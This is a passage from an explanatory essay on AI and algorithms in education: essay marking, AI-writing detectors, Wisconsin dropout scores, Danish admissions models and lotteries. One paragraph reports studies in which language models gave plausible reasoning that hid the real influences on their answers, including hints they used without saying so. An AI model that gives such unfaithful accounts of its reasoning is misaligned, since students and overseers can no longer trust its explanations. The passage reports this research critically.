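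The models were at least consistent. When the researchers resubmitted 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4, the least consistent, did so 84 percent of the time. The models also agreed with each other more than with human markers, so if a university reviewed Mina's mark by running a second model, it would probably get a similar result, including any mistake the models share.

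OPRAISE found two such mistakes. The models pulled marks towards the middle, and they gave slightly higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Human marks had almost no relationship with these features. A student writing in her second language could plausibly lose marks this way, although OPRAISE didn't test this.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a much stronger pull towards the middle. They had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays under four sets of conditions. In seven of the eight combinations of version and conditions, ChatGPT's average mark was higher than the human average of 66.1, by up to 7.3 marks. But their statistical model predicted that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a human had given 50, and about 67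 to one that a human had given 80.

Some of this squeeze may reflect human error. Each essay had only one human marker, and the researchers used those marks to pick essays across a wide range. An essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so even a perfect second marker would tend to give it a bit less. But this is unlikely to explain why essays 30 marks apart got almost the same prediction.

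ChatGPT's overall mark for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a gap of 40 marks for one essay, but that was in the mark for organisation, one of seven criteria.

If this pattern is common, appeals will correct only some of the errors. A student whose weak essay gets 66 has no reason to complain, and a student whose excellent essay gets 67 may not realise that it deserved more. In a response to the Australian consultation, KPMG's AI forum argued that the burden of contesting decisions shouldn't fall only on victims. For AI marking, this would mean people re-marking a random sample of essays whether or not anyone appeals.

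Essay marks are probably the hardest to contest. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, tested AI marking of structured questions, essays and scientific plots. As their title indicates, they think the validity of the marks depends on how far a marker can check the work against explicit criteria. A marker can make many more of these checks on a physics calculation than on an essay on memory.

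### Comparing essays instead of marking them

No More Marking, a British company that sells AI-assisted assessment to schools, reports better results with comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Software then combines thousands of these choices into a scale. The company had first asked language models to mark one piece at a time, but they made "baffling errors", according to its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*.

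In a 2025 trial covered by Schools Week, AI agreed with 81 percent of 3,640 human decisions, while human judges in the previous assessment had agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives current figures of 82–83 percent for AI agreement with humans and about 85 percent for agreement between humans. Agreement was lower in history, at 77 percent, in a trial described in Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*. These percentages can't be compared with those for degree classes, because two judges choosing between two essays at random would agree half the time.

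Agreement also doesn't prove that a mark is good. Christodoulou, who runs the company's education work, and Wheadon, who runs the company, give the example of a model that measured only the length of an essay. It would be perfectly reliable, because it always gave the same answer, but not valid, because length isn't what teachers want to measure. They argue that their own system is valid because its scores rise with pupils' age as expected, and because most of the large disagreements between the AI and human judges come from human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. This evidence is useful, but the people who decide which side was wrong in each disagreement also sell the system. Outside experts could check those decisions without knowing which judgement was the AI's.

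AI has to transcribe a handwritten script before a model can judge it. No More Marking acknowledges in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that the transcription sometimes improves the writing or adds sense that wasn't there, which can lead to a wrong judgement. The company says it has a system for catching these errors. A pupil who appeals should still see the transcript, because otherwise she may base her appeal on a text that differs from the one the model judged.

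No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes a newer system for marking mock GCSEs, which the company piloted with 14 schools in summer 2026. AI ranks every script. Each teacher then marks six or seven scripts without seeing the AI's results, and software uses the teachers' marks to adjust the AI's scale. If a teacher's mark is very different from the AI's, the system flags the script, and a senior marker can override the result.

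This gives a reviewer independence and power. But a script can be flagged only if a teacher has marked it, and teachers mark only a small sample. A pupil whose script isn't in the sample would have to spot the mistake herself and persuade someone to look. That seems acceptable for a mock exam, which is largely meant to show pupils what to work on, but it would be a serious gap in a real exam.

### Why the comment may not explain the mark

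In OPRAISE's study, language models wrote feedback three to eight times as long as the human markers' feedback. When the researchers made the lengths equal, staff and students in focus groups struggled to tell the two apart. Mina might therefore receive a full page explaining her 58, and that page could describe her essay's faults fairly without describing what produced the mark.

A language model generates text one piece at a time, each based on all the text before it. If it writes the mark first, the reasons have to fit that mark. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the mark, but so can anything else in the text it received, even if the reasons don't mention it.

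In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model built to reason in writing before it answers, mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time. Later models may mention such influences more often, but a student can't tell from an AI-generated comment alone whether it gives the real reasons for a mark.

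Kay and colleagues found something similar in marking. GPT-5.1's average mark was 3.6 marks below the human average when it received only an essay and the marking criteria, but 7.3 marks above when it received the same essays one after another in a single conversation. The way the researchers entered the essays therefore changed the average by about 11 marks, enough to move many students up or down a class. The researchers suspect that marks drifted upwards during the conversation, though they didn't test this. If Mina lost 11 marks because her essay was first in the queue, she would be very unlikely to learn this from a comment on her use of evidence.

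Asking the model why it gave the student 58 wouldn't help, because the answer would be more generated text. A reviewer could learn more by resubmitting the essay in a new conversation, then trying versions with the same argument but plainer or fancier vocabulary, to see whether the mark changed. This requires the exact model, instructions and settings that produced the original mark, so Citron's audit trail would be useful here. Vendors update their models often, so a university that kept only the mark and the comment might be unable to repeat the marking a term later.

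Human examiners also rationalise their marks, and nobody can rerun an examiner to check the explanation. But Mina needs to know only whether her essay deserves 58. An academic who marks it again without seeing the first mark can tell her that directly, even if she never learns how either marker really reached that mark.

### New Zealand's AI marking

New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, has used automated text scoring since 2025 to mark a national literacy writing assessment. The assessment has real consequences for students, who usually take it in Year 10, at about 14 or 15. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, the main reason was speed, since schools wanted results in time to help students before their next attempt.

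NZQA first tried the system on the work of 36,000 students. NZQA's head told 1News (*AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests*, 2025) that the agreement rate was 80 percent, the same as with human markers. In May 2025 the system marked over 55,000 assessments. NZQA (2025) states that experienced markers checked more than a third of these, choosing those near the pass boundary, and that results came out three and a half weeks sooner.

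Having people check marks near the boundary is a sensible use of their time, because on a pass-or-fail assessment a small error changes the result only for a student close to the line. But these checks won't catch a large error, such as a good but unusual essay that the software places far below a pass. An outside review by NZCER (2026), New Zealand's educational research council, identified six outliers. NZQA investigated them and added checks that can send odd scripts to a human marker. A second NZCER review, in August 2026, compared human and AI scores for each part of the marking guide and by gender. New Zealand has therefore published much more about its system than most vendors publish about theirs.

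NZQA also claims that the results were at least as accurate as human marking. If the correct mark is defined as the one a single human marker gave, software can't be more accurate than that marker, so testing the claim requires a better standard, such as a mark agreed by several experts.

The secondary teachers' union, the PPTA, opposes going much further. Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025) reported that NZQA was confident AI could mark almost all school assessments by 2028. The union's president, Chris Abercrombie, responded in August 2025. In the radio interview Heather du Plessis-Allan Drive's *Chris Abercrombie*, he said that markers sometimes have to infer what a student is trying to say, and he doubted that AI could do this yet. The same week, the Auckland Secondary Principals' Association called the idea of AI marking most student work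 "dangerous", according to RNZ's *Government should match enthusiasm for AI with investment in teachers* (2025). The union was still objecting in September 2026, when the Otago Daily Times used its message as a headline, *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

A teachers' union has an obvious interest in who does the marking, but Abercrombie's point can be tested. If he is right, human markers should disagree with the software most often about thoughtful but clumsily written scripts. Average agreement of 80 percent could hide this, because such scripts may be rare. His point is also a better argument against replacing markers in history or English than in a literacy test, where much of the purpose is to test clear writing.

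### The academic judgement rule

If a human lecturer had given Mina a mark of 58, she would have had very little chance of getting it changed. The Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints in England and Wales, from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". Courts also refuse to decide what mark a student deserves. Mina could have complained that the university had ignored its own procedures or added up her marks wrongly, but not that the examiner had underrated her essay.

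There is a decent reason for the rule. A judge who knows no psychology can't sensibly re-mark a psychology essay, and many disappointed students would keep asking for another opinion if they could. But the rule also leaves students with no way to challenge a mark when the examiner is wrong.

In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities may lose this protection if they use AI to mark. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". Dickinson reads the rule as protecting a mark because an expert looked at the work and formed a view. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, so students can dispute whether anyone formed a view, even though they can't dispute the view itself.

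Universities usually reply that an academic checks the AI's mark and signs it off. Dickinson doubts that this is enough, since people tend to accept a number they have already seen. He cites a 2026 experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI stayed 22 percent further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too high, the source made no difference. If markers elsewhere behave the same way, a quick check would be least effective for students whose marks are too low, who have the best reason to appeal.

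Dickinson quotes an Ofqual working paper that concludes there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every answer. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports similar results from a trial supported by Jisc, which provides technology to British universities and colleges. Human oversight was harder to arrange than expected and might not save academics any time.

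Dickinson's argument is good where a university lets AI mark first and has staff approve the results in bulk. It's much weaker where an academic reads each essay, even if she has seen the AI's mark, because an expert influenced by a bad suggestion has still formed a view. It doesn't apply if she marks alone and the university uses AI only to find marks that deserve a second look, one of the uses OPRAISE considers. The OIA hasn't yet ruled on a case where AI was officially part of the marking, so nobody knows how it would distinguish these cases.

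Winning the argument might not get Mina a better mark either. The OIA wouldn't mark her essay, and would more likely tell the university to have an academic do it. If AI tends to be generous to weaker essays, as Kay and colleagues found, some students who demanded a human marker would get a lower mark. Mina couldn't challenge the new mark, because it would be an academic judgement.

### Accused by an AI-writing detector

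Mina's second problem is more serious, because a finding of misconduct could end her degree. Some AI-writing detectors measure how predictable the wording is, since language models tend to produce likely words. Others are models trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays, of which 50 are AI-written. The detector catches 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

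| | AI-written | Written by the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |

The detector is right about 97.6 percent of the essays, but 19 of the 64 students it flags, or 30 percent, are innocent. On this evidence alone, the chance that Mina is guilty is therefore 70 percent. A panel that hears "only 2 percent of honest essays are flagged" might conclude that it is 98 percent.

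As with the absence model, the share of accused students who are innocent depends mostly on the base rate. If 200 of the essays were AI-written, 8 percent of the accused would be innocent, compared with about 69 percent if 10 were. Universities rarely know the true number, so they can't say how likely a flagged student is to be innocent, even when they know the detector's error rates.

The risk of a false alarm also adds up over a degree. If each essay carries an independent 2 percent risk, an honest student who submits 20 essays has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. The risks are probably not independent, though. A student whose natural style the detector tends to classify as artificial may be flagged repeatedly, and a panel could easily mistake the repeated flags for stronger evidence.

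Error rates vary widely between detectors. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because its accuracy was low. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, has said that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of documents. This figure counts a document as flagged only if the detector attributes more than a fifth of the text to AI, and Turnitin has said that it lets some AI writing through to keep the figure low. Vanderbilt University switched the tool off in 2023 after calculating that a 1 percent error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted to Turnitin the year before.

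The best detectors have improved since then. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several on nearly 2,000 passages of human writing and AI versions of them. One commercial product, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind on longer passages, while an open-source detector did badly. But the passages came from sources such as news articles, reviews and novels, not students' essays. A panel therefore needs to know how often the detector that flagged Mina makes errors on writing like hers.

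In the best-known study of non-native writers, also from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 percent of the non-native speakers' essays and almost none of the eighth-graders'. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller range of words, which makes their writing more predictable. The detectors flagged far fewer of the test essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary.

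Turnitin, which wasn't among the seven detectors, responded with its own test. It found false alarm rates of 1.4 percent for English learners and 1.3 percent for native speakers in documents of at least 300 words. These similar rates are evidence against bias in that one product, although the company ran the test. Neither result shows how current detectors treat today's students, many of whom legitimately use AI to check their grammar.

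Even an accurate detector gives Mina little evidence she can dispute. When software finds copied text, it can show the original beside the student's version for anyone to compare, but an AI detector has no original to show. Its percentage is also easy to misread. In Turnitin's report, for example, 92 percent would mean that the software attributes 92 percent of the text to AI, not that there is a 92 percent chance she cheated. Turnitin tells universities not to punish students based on the score alone.

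An accused student can offer evidence of how she wrote the essay, such as drafts, notes and the document's editing history, and she can answer questions about it in person. This is better evidence than a score, but asking for it can amount to making her prove her innocence. A student who wrote the essay in one sitting, or who freezes in interviews, may have nothing convincing to show. The university made the accusation, so it should have to support it with evidence besides the score, such as invented references in the essay or an argument the student can't explain.

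An innocent student can be cleared too late for it to be much of a remedy, as a case at the Australian Catholic University shows. A nursing student there waited months for the university to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she was applying for jobs. The broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. Some students had to hand over notes and browsing histories. The university had stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

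Some students have won in court. In 2026 a New York judge annulled Adelphi University's finding that a student had used AI to write a history paper. Few students can afford a lawsuit, so a fair hearing inside the university matters much more to most of them.

The OIA has dealt with the opposite accusation, in a case described by Wonkhe. An MBA student relied on a detection tool to complain that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA accepted that the marker's description of the marking deserved more weight than the tool's result. Mina could fairly ask for the same treatment, since a marker accused of using AI also has a motive to lie.

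If a student wins her challenge because the detector misreads people who write in a second language, the university should search its records for other cases in which the detector's score counted and reopen them. Some of those students will have accepted a penalty because they saw no way to argue with a percentage, and they won't know anything has changed unless the university tells them.

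## Would a simpler rule or a lottery be easier to justify?

Mina's appeals were difficult partly because nobody could explain the scores she was disputing. A school or college can avoid that problem by choosing a method that people can understand, such as a short published rule or a lottery. But a simple method may pick the wrong students more often.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department began giving public schools a dropout risk score for every middle-school student. The Dropout Early Warning System calculated the score from more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores, absences, suspensions, race and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them later.

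| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
| Low | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The labels sorted students well, since those labeled high risk were about ten times as likely as those labeled low risk to fail to graduate on time. But most students labeled high risk did graduate on time. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported in 2023 that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time.

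The Markup also obtained an internal analysis in which the department found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. But Perdomo and colleagues found that among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80 percent, white students scored about 35 out of 100 and non-white students about 60. Lower scores meant higher risk, so a school that started with the highest-risk students would have helped the white students first. Both findings can be true, because Black students graduated on time less often and different base rates can produce different false alarm rates.

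Students could hardly object to labels they had never heard of. In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, Townsend (2023) recounts that she and Maurice Newton, who led their high school's Black Student Union, learned about the system only when a reporter from The Markup contacted them. By then the system was about ten years old.

It is unclear whether the labels helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for high risk. These students were otherwise nearly alike, so the label would probably explain any difference in their graduation rates. The high-risk label seemed to raise the on-time graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. Five points would be a large benefit, so the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the labels failed. *Bridging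 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state neither told schools how to respond to a score nor systematically recorded what help they gave.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 and told districts to use local data instead. It was still evaluating the system's future in August 2026. The state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92 percent in 2024–25, but that is weak evidence about the withdrawal's effect, because most of those graduates had passed through eighth grade while the scores were in use.

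### Helping schools instead of picking students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knew about students and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as school size, average maths scores and local incomes. They then used each model to pick the 11 percent of students at highest risk from a test group of about 40,000.

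Of the students the full model picked, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those the school-based model picked. If each model picked 4,400 students, about 1,720 of the full model's picks wouldn't graduate on time, compared with about 1,410 of the school-based model's.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that this gap needn't matter. If tutoring raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group produces 220 more graduates. But if tutoring instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, it produces about 215 more graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The students in the second group had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

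The school-based method is easier to defend to parents, and it allows help that can't be given to students individually, such as smaller classes. A tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts came from five of its more than 500 high schools. England's formula also judged students by their schools, but it used the result to limit their grades, whereas this method would use it to send help.

The school-based alternative still used complex machine learning, though, and its inputs included the racial make-up of districts. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that ranking districts by past results might do nearly as well, but their main comparison didn't test that.

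It also works best where disadvantage is concentrated in particular places. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming it would work in a city like New York. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) found that even in highly segregated St. Louis, choosing individuals for help was significantly better than methods that didn't target individuals.

### What Danish universities could gain from a model

Danish universities rank most applicants by their average school grade, a rule any applicant can understand. Some applicants also ask for a human assessment. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, tested whether models could better predict which applicants would complete their degree.

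The main models used applicants' individual grades and chosen programme. The simplest, logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. The most complex was a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots. The table shows how often each method ranked a randomly chosen student who finished above a randomly chosen student who didn't. Guessing would give 50 percent.

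| Ranking method | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Average grade and programme | Up to 64.6% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% |
| Transformer | 69.6% |

None of these methods predicts very well, but the differences matter when universities turn people away. Denmark had recently decided to cut student places by 10 percent, so Nielsen and colleagues simulated rejecting the lowest-ranked tenth of students in each programme. The completion rate among the rejected students was at least 9.8 percentage points lower when they were ranked by a model than when they were ranked by average grades. For every 1,000 students rejected, using the model would mean turning away about 100 fewer who would have finished. Compared with human assessment, the model's advantage was at least 6.5 points, although applicants who had chosen that route differed from the rest.

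Nielsen and colleagues estimate that even logistic regression would bring the government $86 million more a year in tax revenue. The transformer would produce another 136 graduates and $31 million a year, but nobody can yet reliably explain its individual predictions. The estimated running costs are $16.6 million a year, almost all from staff overruling the model and making the selection worse.

The outcome data behind these figures cover only admitted students, and the researchers assumed that the new policy wouldn't lead students to switch programmes. Applicants might also choose easier school courses if they thought it would improve their chances under the model.

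Still, the study shows that a very simple rule can perform noticeably worse than a more complex model, and that most of the gain doesn't require an opaque one. A university could publish the weights in a logistic regression and let applicants enter their grades in an online calculator. The calculation would be harder to follow than an average, but much easier than a transformer's.

### The argument against deciding by prediction

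*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole category of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and that make or shape a decision about that person. Wisconsin's scores and the Danish proposal fit this definition, but a model trained to copy teachers' marks doesn't.

"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight important systems, including Navigate, a tool that predicts which college students will drop out, for evidence of seven recurring problems. It reports at least partial evidence of every problem in every system, though for Navigate most of it was indirect. It concludes that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developers and institutions behind them can answer the objections.

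One reply is that every alternative also sorts people, often less accurately. Most of the seven objections do apply to a simple grade cutoff.

| Objection to predictive decisions | Does it apply to a grade cutoff? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Yes, since low grades don't show who would benefit from tutoring |
| The measured outcome isn't what the institution really cares about | Yes, since grades are also a proxy |
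| The training data don't match the people being judged | Partly, since a cutoff chosen for past students may not suit new ones |
| People's futures are hard to predict | Yes, and a cutoff may predict them less well |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Yes |
| Proper appeals use up the time the system saves | Less, since a student can check her grades against the cutoff |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Yes, since students can repeat a year to raise their grades |

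Human judgment has similar problems. Townsend's counselor wouldn't recommend her for advanced courses because her grades had slipped. After Newton encouraged her, she took two anyway and enjoyed them.

The first objection is the most serious for early warning systems. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is very likely to leave school because she is moving to another city. The prediction may be right, but tutoring won't stop her from leaving. Even so, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk tended to do more good than choosing at random. Helping those who would benefit most could do even more good, but predicting who they are is much harder.

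Wang and colleagues' better argument for simple rules is that the public can debate them. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials set priorities by categories such as age and occupation instead of calculating each person's risk of death. People could work out when their turn would come and argue about whether health workers deserved to go first. Similarly, if a school reserves tutors for students who failed maths, parents can argue that it should include students who failed English, which is easier than disputing the weights in a model.

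Their presumption is therefore a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, provided the alternative must meet the same standard. Denmark's long use of the grade average doesn't justify rejecting students who would have finished.

### When to draw lots

Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, in which a college sets a minimum standard and draws lots among everyone who meets it. This makes most sense when the college can tell which applicants are qualified but can't meaningfully rank them. A ranking that changes when the training data change slightly, as Daniel's did, already depends a good deal on luck, and a lottery makes the role of luck public.

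The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that if several people have a claim to something that can't be divided, giving it to the person with the strongest claim leaves everyone else's claim unmet, while a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies this idea through a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If three applicants for one place have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances are 45, 30 and 25 percent. A ranking would give the first applicant the place every time. The paper also argues that randomising can prevent systemic exclusion, where many institutions rely on similar scores and all reject the same person.

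The argument for a lottery is weaker when differences in need are large and easy to see. For example, a student who can't read shouldn't have to win a draw against one who would just like extra practice.

For decades, the Netherlands used lotteries to fill oversubscribed degree courses such as medicine, sometimes with results that many people found absurd. Tes' *Lottery costs top medical student university place* reports the case of Meike Vernooy, who averaged 9.6 out of 10 in her exams but lost the draw, in a year when 6,072 people applied for 1,750 medical places. Erasmus University tried to admit her anyway, and the government reprimanded it. The country later guaranteed places to applicants with very high grades, then abolished the lottery in 2017 because many people thought it unfair.

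Selection remained controversial after it replaced the lotteries. DutchNews (2023) reported that the education minister was concerned that the student body had become less diverse since then. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system* reports that more than forty students told a lobby group they had deliberately repeated a school year to improve their grades. It also reports conflicting evidence on whether selection finds better medical students. Researchers at Groningen found little difference between the results of selected students and lottery winners, while Maastricht University found that selected students did better.

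Parliament allowed lotteries again, and 26 programmes planned to use them in 2025–26, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Minister wants institutions to better explain selection procedures*. Groningen's medical school offered places to applicants who drew numbers 1 to 400. Three medical programmes now admit students entirely by lottery, while five others still use selection. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* covers the dispute.

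It is still difficult to persuade people to accept lotteries. The liberal-conservative VVD party opposed their return, and most of the American parents Johnson and Zhang surveyed thought a predictive model was fairer than a weighted lottery. A lottery isn't automatically transparent either, as New York parents found when they asked for their children's lottery numbers.

### When simplicity costs students something

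A simpler method works nearly as well when the complex one barely improves the ranking, as with the transformer compared with logistic regression in Denmark. The same is true when the students near the cutoff are so similar that any order among them is mostly noise, or when help would do about as much good for one group as for another. A small school district may also not have data on enough past students to train a reliable model.

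A simple method has a real disadvantage when it discards information that separates students with very different needs or prospects. In Wisconsin, about 10 percent of the test group had less than a 90 percent predicted chance of graduating on time, but the school-based model didn't classify them as high-risk. Many of them were struggling students in successful schools. Those schools may have had more time to notice them, but nobody checked whether they did.

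Before choosing, a district can apply both methods to past students, count those whom only one method would have helped, and publish the results. If the difference is small, the district will struggle to justify a method that parents can't follow. If the difference is large, the district should explain to parents which students the simpler rule would miss.

Wisconsin's dashboard already included one simple rule. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student who had missed more than 20 days in the previous school year counted as high risk for attendance. Ruth could have checked that herself. If she had attended regularly the year before, the rule would not have flagged her in October, because her nine absences were all in the current year. For the same reason, it would not have flagged a student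 who had stopped coming to school that September.
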